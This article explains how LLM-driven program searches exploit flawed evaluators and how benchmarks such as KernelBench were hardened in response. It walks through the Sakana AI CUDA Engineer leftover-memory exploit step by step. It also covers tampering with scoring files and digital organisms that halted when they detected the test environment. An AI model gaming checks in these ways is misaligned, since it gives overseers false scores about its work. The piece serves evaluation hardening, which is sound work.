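# Evaluation exploits found by language-model-driven program search, and how evaluators were hardened

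## How language models search for programs, and what the evaluator decides

Program search improves software automatically. A large language model proposes a change to a program. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, and the versions with good scores become the starting points for further changes. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the search returns the best-scoring program. Researchers have used the method to find new mathematical constructions, to schedule jobs in data centres and to speed up kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor (GPU).

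A search can produce far more programs than anyone will read, so the people who run it rely on the score. Several gains that developers announced in 2025 came from flaws in the evaluator rather than better programs. They include the speedups of the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote GPU kernels, and one result of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In an evaluation exploit, a program uses such a flaw to score higher without the improvement the designers wanted to measure. Many papers call this reward hacking or objective hacking.

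### The loop, step by step

The method in its current form goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch found larger cap sets than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points on a certain grid, no three of them in a line. FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented FunSearch's successor, also called AlphaEvolve, which evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. Open-source versions followed, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

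A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be almost empty. For cap sets, it was a function that gave every point a priority of zero. Usually the model can change only part of the code. FunSearch kept a fixed skeleton around the one function it was searching for, and AlphaEvolve's users put comment markers around the blocks the model may rewrite.

The search begins each round by choosing parents from the archive, which stores earlier candidates. A candidate is any program version that the search proposes. FunSearch favours short, high-scoring candidates. It also divides the archive into islands that evolve separately, which preserves variety for a while. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and refills each with a copy of one of the best programs from the others, which spreads whatever scores best.

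FunSearch then puts two parent programs into the prompt in order of score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and has the model write the next version. AlphaEvolve uses longer prompts, which include a description of the problem and several earlier programs with their scores and output. Its model replies with passages of code to find and the text to replace them with.

The evaluator then runs the new candidate. FunSearch discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or return something invalid, and combines the scores on the test inputs into one, such as their mean. AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and run those that need more computation only on candidates that pass. It can also call a separate language model to grade a quality that is hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

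Finally, the candidate goes into the archive with its score and a link to its parent, and the loop starts again. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the stages for a single candidate as initialized, generating, evaluating and completed. The parent links trace a candidate's lineage, its chain of ancestors back to the starting program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each and found a median of only six steps from the starting program to the winner on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. With so few steps, one edit that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can account for most of a gain.

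Only the evaluator checks the programs in this loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it as the guard against the model's plausible but false ideas. It works well for cap sets, because a few lines of code can check every triple of points. In other fields the check is harder to write, and the user has to write it. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the models, the archive and the prompts, while the customer designs the evaluator. Designing the evaluator can be most of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that would steer the search towards valid solutions.

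### A search that goes wrong in three generations

An invented example shows what happens when the evaluator has a gap. The task is to sort lists of 1,000 numbers as fast as possible. The starting program, A, is a bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers until the list is sorted, and it takes 40 milliseconds. The evaluator runs each candidate on some test lists and checks whether any number in the output is larger than the one after it. If so, the candidate scores zero. Otherwise its score is 40 milliseconds divided by its own time, so A scores 1. The archive holds the three best candidates. In each generation the top two have one child each, except in the first, when A is alone and has two.

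The gap is that the checker tests only for order. It never asks whether the output contains the numbers that went in.

| Generation | Candidate (parent) | What it returns | Time (ms) | Score | Archive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | sorted list | 40 | 1 | A |
| 1 | B (A) | sorted list, by merge sort | 4 | 10 | |
| 1 | C (A) | the smallest number only | 2 | 20 | C, B, A |
| 2 | D (C) | empty list | 0.01 | 4,000 | |
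| 2 | E (B) | sorted list, by a better merge sort | 2.5 | 16 | D, C, E |
| 3 | F (D) | empty list | 0.008 | 5,000 | |
| 3 | G (C) | sorted list, by merge sort | 4 | 10 | F, D, C |

B and C are both attempts at merge sort, which splits a list into halves, sorts each half and merges them. C has an ordinary bug in its merge step, which stops as soon as one half runs out and leaves out the rest of the other. Merging two single numbers therefore keeps only the smaller, and after all the merges C returns only the smallest number in the list. That one-number list is in order, and C is faster than B because it moves less data, so C takes first place.

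In generation 2, the edit to C adds a shortcut for empty input, a common precaution, but reverses the condition. The resulting program, D, returns an empty list for every input that is *not* empty. An empty list also has no neighbours out of order. E is a real improvement on B, but it scores 16 while D scores 4,000.

D is now the first choice of parent. Its child F removes the condition and all the unreachable code beneath it, and runs slightly faster. G, a child of C, fixes the error in the merge step and sorts correctly, but the fix reduces its score to half of C's, so it does not enter the archive. E drops out of the archive. After three generations, the search reports a 5,000-fold speedup, but the archive contains no program that sorts, and every later candidate will descend from one that does not.

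If the evaluator had checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, C, D and F would have scored zero and E would have won. Anyone adding this check after generation 3 would also have to rescore the archive, which still contains the old scores, and restore E from the logs.

The scoring formula matters as much as the check. In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' code for cap sets, the evaluator first tests that the set is valid and only then returns its size as the score. An empty set also passes the test, but it scores zero. In the sorting search, however, doing less work raises the score, so the formula rewards candidates for moving towards the one thing the checker fails to test.

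### No intent to cheat is needed

The sorting example is based on a real case that predates language models able to write programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and designs inside a computer. One account concerns GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving edits and counting how many tests each version passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In another project, the evaluator limited each program's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

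Some cases look very much like deceit. Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. He paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Rates stayed flat for a time and then rose again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to halt when those inputs appeared. After he made the inputs random, the organisms evolved to perform the rate-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the organisms' actual environment.

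Those organisms were short strings of instructions with no representation of Ofria or his purposes. Random changes produced variants, a few of which happened to behave differently when tested, and his filter removed the others. The same explanation applies to the sorting search, where every bad candidate began as a coding mistake. A language model may sometimes set out to exploit the evaluator, and the text it writes alongside its edits can show this. But exploits can survive without any such plan, because selection keeps programs that score well regardless of how they arose.

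The search also generates variants of the programs it keeps, so one exploit can spread to many candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 600 language-model searches on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The top-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them, but the scorer accepted it and gave it five times the baseline score. In the worst run on that task, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level.

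Such programs rarely won on the scheduling task, where the best program failed a direct check in 3 of 120 runs. But someone who runs many searches and keeps only the best result will end up with an exploit if even one run has found it. A rerun with a different language model produced no such exploit among 118 winners, though the difference is too small to call one model safer. The evaluator made a clearer difference. Oved and colleagues found no degenerate winners on the two geometry tasks, where the scorer validates the output itself.

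### What a language model adds to random mutation

Older forms of program evolution changed programs at random. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses both this kind of operator and a newer one based on a language model. The random operator picks a point in the program's structure and replaces everything below it with randomly generated code. The newer operator gives a language model the parent program and a list of permitted building blocks, asks for one variant, and checks its form. If the check fails, the operator returns the reason to the model and lets it try again, up to five times.

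A language model's edits work more often than random ones. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to existing software with the models then available. A little over half of the model's edits compiled, and edits sampled at random from the model compiled and passed the unit tests more often than standard random edits. But when the search built on its own best edits, an older operator that rearranges whole statements produced the largest improvement. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) had used a model trained on code changes paired with the messages in which programmers explained them, so that its edits resembled changes a person might make on purpose. With better edits, a search needs fewer attempts. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch needed millions of model samples and AlphaEvolve needed thousands.

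Using a language model probably affects both which exploits a search finds and whether later versions keep them. Random editing finds flaws that are one small change away, such as returning nothing. A language model can write ten coherent lines in one edit, and its training data include much code for timing, testing and file handling, so it can reach flaws that would otherwise take several coordinated changes. A model that is given two earlier versions in order of score and asked to write the next will also tend to continue whatever the better one was doing, including an exploit.

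A search may add bad code back after deleting it. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. They did not examine exploits separately, but nothing in the finding suggests that exploits are an exception.

### A definition, and a looser usage

The term reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as its first formal definition. It involves two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designers want, and a proxy, which the system optimises in its place. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is its expected return, the total reward it collects on average. With J₁ for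 the proxy and J₂ for the true reward, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The sorting search fits this description if we treat candidate programs as policies. Suppose a program's true value is its speedup if it sorts and zero if it does not. Moving from candidate E to candidate D then raises the proxy score from 16 to 4,000 and lowers the true value from 16 to 0.

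A proxy can be incomplete without being hackable, as their example of a cleaning robot shows. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true value (1 against 2). Leaving things out is harmless as long as their combined value is less than the value of any one thing the proxy still counts.

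Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This does not show that every program evaluator has an exploit, because the proof relies on mathematical features of reinforcement learning, and they also show that unhackable, non-trivial pairs of rewards exist for any finite set of policies. But unhackability is a demanding standard for program evaluators too. Even when a proxy is hackable, a given search may never find a change that raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward.

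Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as a relation between two reward functions, but engineers usually use the term more loosely, for an event in which a particular program exploits a particular scorer. Oved and colleagues use it this way for schedules that skip most of the task. The everyday term also covers programs whose score rises while the true value stays the same, which the inequality excludes because it requires the true value to fall. Everyday usage often suggests some bad faith as well, which is not part of the definition.

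### Four ways a score can mislead

A rising score can also reflect honest work of different kinds. Pelleriti and colleagues list new algorithmic structure, retuned constants and recombined ideas that the model already had, alongside overfitting to the evaluator. When the score misleads, the cause is usually one of these:

- The check has a bug and passes a wrong answer. An evolved controller for braking aircraft applied so much force that a number in the simulator overflowed to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.
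- The task has a flaw that makes a correct answer worthless. In an experiment on learning to avoid poison, food and poison always alternated, so networks did well by reversing their last choice and ignoring what was in front of them.
- The candidate fits the visible tests. On one programming-contest problem ShinkaEvolve's score rose on the public tests, while its rating on the private ones fell by 1,610 points.
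- The candidate alters the scoring code or its records. A program under evolution deleted the files that held the target outputs, and the evaluator, finding nothing to compare against, awarded full marks.

These exploits need different repairs. A stricter check fixes the overflow, but no check on the answers would have helped in the poison experiment, where the answers were right, so the researchers had to shuffle the order of the items. Wasteful baselines belong with the poison experiment because a correct but unremarkable rewrite will look like a discovery if the reference program in a speed comparison does needless work. Fitting to visible tests shows up only on a held-out test that the search never sees. Whether to call this fitting an exploit is partly a matter of taste, since such a program may solve the visible cases properly.

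Altering the scoring is different in that the evaluator's code may be sound until the candidate runs. Skalse and colleagues call this reward tampering and treat it as a special case of reward hacking. The remedy is to keep the scoring code and its files where the candidate cannot reach them. Tampering can also corrupt the scores of other candidates. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which one program deleted the target files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to every other program in the population too. The researchers found the program responsible only when they inspected the programs by hand.

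## The AI CUDA Engineer and how to check a surprising speedup

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a program search that wrote GPU kernels, some of them supposedly 100 times faster than the standard ones. Outsiders ran the published kernels and found problems. Within days of the announcement, the company admitted that its evaluator had let some kernels avoid the correctness check and that the search could also exploit flaws in the tasks.

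### The claim and the apology

The AI CUDA Engineer took code written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and rewrote it in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. PyTorch already runs common operations on kernels that specialists have tuned for years, so large speedups on them would be remarkable. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) presented the system in *The AI CUDA Engineer* as the first comprehensive framework for discovering and optimising CUDA kernels automatically.

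Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, describes three stages in the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models first translated PyTorch code into working CUDA kernels. A program search then evolved the kernels for speed and logged each version, and the last stage combined kernels from the log. Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over both PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs one operation at a time, and its compiled mode, which first optimises the code as a whole.

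Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported that the largest gains came on narrow operations, such as a product with a diagonal matrix, which ran about 57 times faster. Two complete image-recognition networks ran only 1.24 and 1.4 times faster, well below the range in the headline. Halfacree also reported that Sakana AI had thrown out some early results before the announcement because the system had exploited the evaluation by reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

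Sakana AI released more than 17,000 kernels with the paper, and outside users who tested them could not confirm the speedups. In a statement reproduced on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked one of these users, who posts as main_horse, for identifying that the system had found a way to "cheat". The company said the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as further exploits in the tasks. (The sentence about memory is the company's own, though Clark attributes it to a Twitter user.) Sakana AI apologised to its readers, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised a revised paper.

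Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. He said preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be 1.1 to 2 times as fast, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a headline for a Nikkei Asia report.

Some of the published kernels were slow even by the company's own figures. On Sakana AI's archive page for a plain matrix product, many entries list the figures 0.06 and 0.11, which appear to be speedups over PyTorch's two modes. If so, those kernels took 9 to 17 times as long as the code they were meant to replace.

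### How leftover memory passed the check

Sakana AI's statement does not explain the memory exploit. *KernelBench v0.1* offers a likely explanation. It comes from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, the set of 250 PyTorch tasks from which Sakana AI took its problems. One exploit it lists is a kernel that does nothing but passes because the evaluator reads its output from the same memory that the reference implementation used.

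This can happen because of how PyTorch manages GPU memory. When a program has finished with an array, PyTorch keeps the memory for later use and does not erase it. The next request for an array of that size may get the same block, with the old numbers still in it. The exploit then takes four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the reference on the test inputs, and a block of GPU memory now holds the right answer.
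2. PyTorch marks the block as free but leaves its contents alone.
3. The candidate asks for an uncleared output array of the same size, and PyTorch hands it that block.
4. The candidate writes little or nothing and returns the array. The evaluator compares it with the right answer and finds no difference.

The memory can be free by then, even though the evaluator needs the reference's answer for the comparison, because the evaluator may have copied the answer elsewhere or the reference may have produced it twice. For example, suppose a reference multiplies two lower-triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal, and then sets everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product is already lower-triangular, so the second operation produces an identical array. The reference returns the second array and frees the first, which also contains the answer.

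Good kernels also request uncleared memory, because they overwrite every element and clearing the array first would waste time, so the request doesn't indicate bad intent. A candidate can also pass this way while doing some of the work. If a kernel starts too few threads (the GPU's parallel workers), it computes only part of its output and finishes early, and the rest of the array still holds the reference's results. This is an ordinary programming mistake, like the broken merge step in the sorting example.

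Fresh random inputs alone do not fix the problem. If the reference still runs first on each new input, it leaves the answer in memory, where the candidate can read it. The evaluator has to run the candidate first, run the two in separate processes, or overwrite the free memory with junk before the candidate starts.

### The rewritten paper

In September 2025 the team published a substantially different paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench and examined how far flaws in KernelBench had raised the scores. The team ran a new version of its search, with newer language models, on 200 KernelBench tasks, half of them single operations (level 1) and half short sequences of operations (level 2). The kernels averaged a speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell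 to 1.49 when the team left out tasks it considered compromised, mostly because their reference implementations were wasteful or their outputs hardly varied.

These numbers come from the new run, so they do not show how the February kernels would have scored under a sound evaluator.

The paper's tables list 19 excluded tasks at level 1 and 69 at level 2. That makes 88 of the 200 and leaves 112. If both averages are plain means, the excluded tasks must have averaged about 5.2 times:

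(200 × 3.13 − 112 × 1.49) / 88 ≈ 5.2

A few extreme results can account for much of such a gap. The paper prints two kernels from excluded tasks, with speedups of 51 and 124 times. If the average of 3.13 included them, dropping just those two tasks would lower it to about 2.3, accounting for half of the fall.

The comparison shows that the headline average depended heavily on tasks where a high score means little. Lange and colleagues go further and attribute the speedups largely to exploiting loopholes in the benchmark. That may well be right, but the two averages cover different sets of tasks, and other differences between the sets could also lower the figure. Level 2 tasks, which are sequences of operations, made up half of the original set but make up only 28% of what remains. A sequence can be sped up in a way that a single operation can't, because one kernel can do several steps without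 writing intermediate results to memory. The average might therefore have dropped somewhat even if every excluded task had been sound.

Another problem is that the filter checks tasks, not kernels, so it removes good kernels along with bad tasks and keeps bad kernels whose tasks look fine. About 60 of the 88 exclusions were based only on a language model's opinion that the reference did needless work. A cleaner experiment would repair the faulty tasks, keep all 200, and time the same kernels again.

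### Two fast kernels, and whether they cheat

Lange and colleagues call the two printed kernels "cheating" kernels, in quotation marks. The first multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix D has numbers d₁, d₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so each entry of the product is

(DB)ᵢⱼ = dᵢ Bᵢⱼ.

The product is the matrix B with each row multiplied by one number. The PyTorch reference carries out a full matrix product, in which most of the multiplications are by zero. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, a full product takes about 137 billion operations, while scaling the rows takes about 17 million. The kernel scales the rows and runs 51 times faster than the reference. The 57-fold speedup Sakana AI reported in February was for the same kind of operation.

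The second kernel is for a longer task that performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a constant, and applies a softmax, a tanh and a scaling factor. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. The averaging leaves only one number in each list, so softmax returns eˣ / eˣ = 1 for any x. Every output therefore equals tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The kernel writes that value and runs 124 times faster than the reference.

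A quick look at the second kernel's source would not reveal this. It contains long nested loops for the convolution, with comments about efficient memory access, but never uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. According to a comment near the end, a softmax over a single value is always 1. The loops are also wrong, since they skip terms that belong in the sum when the convolution moves in steps of two. No test of the output could detect this error, because the output does not depend on the loops.

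It is hard to call either kernel a cheat based on its output. The instructions for the search were to produce a faster kernel and "Make sure the CUDA kernel returns the correct result." Both kernels do so for the task as written. Human engineers simplify formulas in the same way, and compilers do it automatically. The 51-fold speedup would be useful in a program that really contained the wasteful diagonal product, although one line of PyTorch that multiplies the rows directly would probably achieve most of it.

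The opposing argument is that someone who asks for a fast convolution kernel and gets one that returns a constant has learned nothing about how well the system writes convolutions. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar KernelBench task whose output is always zero. They grant that a kernel that just writes zeros is arguably a valid optimisation, but they exclude the task because nobody intended that solution. NIST, the US standards institute, holds evaluators responsible for ensuring that their tasks and scoring capture what they intended.

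"Task flaw" therefore seems a better description of these two kernels than "cheating". They still count as evaluation exploits, though, and the speedup of 124 times shouldn't be quoted as evidence of skill at writing kernels. A kernel that returns leftover memory is much worse, because it gives wrong answers when run alone.

The diagonal kernel does have a fault, which appears only at some matrix sizes. It processes the matrix in tiles of 8 rows by 128 columns, and if the matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, some threads fall outside it. According to a comment in the code, these threads write nothing, but they actually write zeros, which land in the next row or beyond the end of the array. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 divides evenly and gives the right result. KernelBench tests each task at only one size, so a kernel like this can pass and later corrupt someone's data.

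### A review of the archive in 2026

Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA separately checked the February kernels. They had built their own system for writing kernels and wanted to compare it with Sakana AI's published archive, which by then held about 30,000 kernels. They chose 59 KernelBench problems that matter for current language models. For each problem, they used a language model to review the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If the model flagged the kernel for exploiting the benchmark or only calling PyTorch's own operations, they moved on to the next-fastest.

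The archive had no correct kernel for 2 of the 59 problems. The review found an acceptable kernel for 52 of the other 57. The model found no issue in 28 of the accepted kernels and only minor ones in 24, such as an assumption about how the input is laid out in memory. It read 450 candidates in total. Since the review of each problem stopped at the first acceptable kernel, the model must have rejected roughly 400, though many of the rejections may come from the five problems where no kernel passed.

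The 52 accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13 times. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n speedups, so one huge value affects it less than it would a plain mean. For speedups of 1 and 100, the plain mean is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. The 1.13 therefore cannot be compared directly with the 1.49 from the rewritten paper, which also comes from different kernels and tasks.

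Hari and colleagues did not run any of the archive's kernels. Sakana AI measured the speedups and made the first judgement of correctness. A model that reads code could easily miss a kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten, so some of the 52 may still be wrong. The comparison was also used to show that NVIDIA's system was better, so its developers had little reason to be generous to the archive's kernels. Even so, 1.13 is at the low end of Ha's estimate and far below 10.

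### Checking a speedup yourself

The cheapest check needs no GPU. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the hardware has a maximum rate for each. Since a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, the shortest possible time is the larger of the two:

t_min = max(operations / peak rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The Scaling Intelligence Lab works this out for a product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100, the NVIDIA GPU that both Lange's and Hari's teams used. Each entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100's peak rate for numbers in the 16-bit format BF16 is about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once moves about 100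 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The minimum runtime is the larger of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds.

Dividing the reference's time by t_min gives the largest possible speedup. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for this product, no kernel that does the full work can be more than about 1.4 times faster. A 100-fold speedup would need a reference that takes 14 milliseconds, or runs at 1% of the speed the hardware can reach. A very large claimed speedup is therefore as much a reason to suspect the reference as the kernel.

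The limit depends on the number format and on the work the task requires. A kernel may convert 32-bit inputs to 16-bit numbers and calculate faster, if the evaluator's tolerance allows it. Hari and colleagues therefore use a 16-bit limit and flag a kernel only when its time is more than 10% below that limit. A correct kernel can also beat the limit if the limit includes unnecessary work. On the figures above, the limit for the diagonal product is about 0.02 milliseconds, a seventh of the limit for a full product.

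Few exploits are fast enough to fail this check. Hari and colleagues found that it flagged kernels less often than their other detectors did, because most kernels that skipped work were still slower than the limit. Passing the check shows only that a kernel's time is physically possible.

The next step is to rerun the kernel in a new process, calling the candidate before the reference. Before either call, the test fills some GPU memory with NaN ("not a number") and frees it, so any element that the kernel fails to write may show up as NaN instead of the right answer. The test uses new random inputs and includes sizes that are not round numbers, since those would expose the diagonal kernel's fault. It also helps to check whether the reference's output changes with the inputs. The softmax kernel would pass every comparison, but the reference's constant output would reveal that the task is flawed.

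Then inspect the baseline. A speedup means little until we know which version of PyTorch it refers to, and whether a competent programmer would have written the reference that way. Lange and colleagues give speedups over both of PyTorch's modes on the H100, and the two can differ enormously:

| Kernel (forward pass) | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 |
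| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 |

The layer-normalisation kernel is twelve times faster than uncompiled PyTorch but more than five times slower than compiled PyTorch. Elsewhere the paper describes its layer-normalisation speedups as relative to compiled PyTorch, which does not fit the table. For cross-entropy, compiled PyTorch is the slower mode, and the kernel's 25-fold gain exists only because that mode is so slow. The fair comparison in both cases is with the faster mode. If the reference itself does needless work, a fair comparison also includes the time for a version rewritten in the simplest sensible way.

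The last check is to read the code, starting from the output, by finding the line that writes each element and tracing the value back to the inputs. In the softmax kernel, this leads to a constant within a few lines, despite all the convolution code above it. Reading the code can also show whether the threads cover the whole array and whether those outside it write nothing. The Scaling Intelligence Lab also warns of candidates that define a CUDA kernel but never call it, or that leave the work to PyTorch or an NVIDIA library. Such a program may be correct and even fast, but the speed does not come from code the search found. The Lab recommends reading any high-scoring kernel carefully even after it has passed every automatic check, because new exploits kept appearing as the Lab patched the old ones.

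## Building a GPU kernel test that is hard to fool

Most of the checks described so far suit someone judging a finished kernel. A search needs them inside its evaluator, because any bad kernel that passes can become a parent of later candidates. Since the AI CUDA Engineer, several groups have rebuilt their kernel tests, usually by replacing an assumption that some candidate had broken with a check. They have changed the tasks, how answers are compared, how kernels are timed, and how the test verifies that the submitted kernel did the computation.

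### Audit the tasks first

No check on a kernel can rescue a task whose right answer is worthless. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, re-examined KernelBench in early 2025, and its filters removed 43 tasks. Lange and colleagues adapted METR's criteria for their rewritten paper. They excluded a task on any of these grounds:

- All its outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01.
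- Its outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 across different random weights and inputs.
- Its output is nearly uniform along an axis.
- New random inputs change the output by less than 0.01.
- The reference does needless work, in the opinion of a language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7).

The first criterion follows from the way evaluators compare numbers. Two correct kernels rarely round in exactly the same way, so a typical check accepts an output ŷ in place of the reference's y if

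|ŷ − y| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. The outputs of a softmax over 10,000 numbers average 0.0001. If a is 0.01, an array of zeros passes. KernelBench's plain softmax task failed all four numerical criteria, although real models use softmax constantly. The operation itself is fine, and the tolerance of 0.00001 that Lange and colleagues use in their own benchmark would reject the zeros.

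The criterion about inputs catches answers that can be predicted without reading the inputs. Suppose the task is to compute the mean squared difference between two arrays, each containing four million random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. The expected answer is 2, and the actual answer varies around it with a standard deviation of √(8 / 4,000,000), or about 0.0014. A program that ignores its inputs and returns 2 will be within 0.01 of the actual answer practically every time. The filter flagged four loss functions of this general kind.

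The test inputs have to come from different distributions, since changing only the random seed gives nearly the same answer each time. When the Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench as v0.1, it wrote a function that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones. Using the function is optional, and the tasks still draw from the normal distribution by default.

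Excluding tasks is quick, but it removed nearly half of Lange and colleagues' 200 tasks. The Lab instead fixed the tasks it could and replaced the rest. It reordered the steps where a softmax followed an averaging step and could only return 1. It also rewrote the tasks on recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step of a sequence to the next, because the old versions kept that state between calls. But it left in some redundant-looking operations that occur in real models, so a large speedup on v0.1 may still come from an inefficient reference.

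Some tasks were also too small. Dozens ran for only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the time spent on the work itself. The task for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. If starting the kernel took 0.005 milliseconds of that, a kernel that did the actual work twice as fast would take 0.009 milliseconds and appear only 1.4 times as fast. The Lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, so the same improvement would appear almost exactly twice as fast. It aimed for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on every task in the first two levels.

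The choice of baseline needs the same care. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They use the PyTorch reference only to define the right answer, and compare speed with a separate, already optimised program. Their score also depends on the hardware limit. If T_b is the baseline's time, T_min the shortest time the hardware allows and T the candidate's time, the score is

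S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it takes 50. A kernel that runs faster than the limit triggers an inspection. Because no valid score exceeds 1, a single flawed task can move the average over 235 problems by at most 0.004, whereas it could move an average of speedups by any amount.

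Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. They calculate that limit from the arrays' shapes, not their contents, so a correct kernel may beat it, as with the diagonal product.

### Compare answers in more than one setting

Running the candidate before the reference prevents it from returning the reference's leftover memory. But if the candidate changes the inputs and the reference then uses the changed version, the two can agree on a wrong answer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 15 KernelBench exploits collected from public reports.

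The fix is to give each program its own copy of the inputs. Lin and colleagues instead compute the reference program's answers separately and pass them to the process that runs the candidate. If the answers arrive before the candidate runs, the candidate could in principle read them, so comparing its output in a separate process would be safer.

A kernel that works on one input may also fail on others, so the tests need to vary. The most explicit rules for varying them are in *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend NPU, an AI processor that plays the same role as a GPU. Each of its 53 operations has 20 public test cases, and the cases across the benchmark have from one to five dimensions. In at least half of each operation's cases, at least one input has a row length that is not a multiple of 512 bytes, the unit in which the processor moves data fastest.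 Many of the awkward lengths are prime numbers such as 1,009. The diagonal-matrix kernel that failed whenever the matrix did not divide evenly into tiles would probably fail these tests. The input values range from zero to the largest number the format can hold, and include infinities and NaN.

Lange and colleagues' robust-kbench also varies the network's initial weights. One configuration of its linear layer has 128 inputs and 10 outputs, while another has 4,096 of each and draws its weights by a different method. A kernel that relies on the values or dimensions of one configuration cannot pass both.

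It also tests backward passes. The forward pass computes a network's output. During training, the backward pass calculates how the error would change with each weight, which the training program uses to adjust the weights. An incorrect backward kernel can ruin training even if the forward kernel gives the right output, and KernelBench does not test backward passes. Four of the 12 kernels that Lange and colleagues report on are for backward passes, as are 46 of the 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench.

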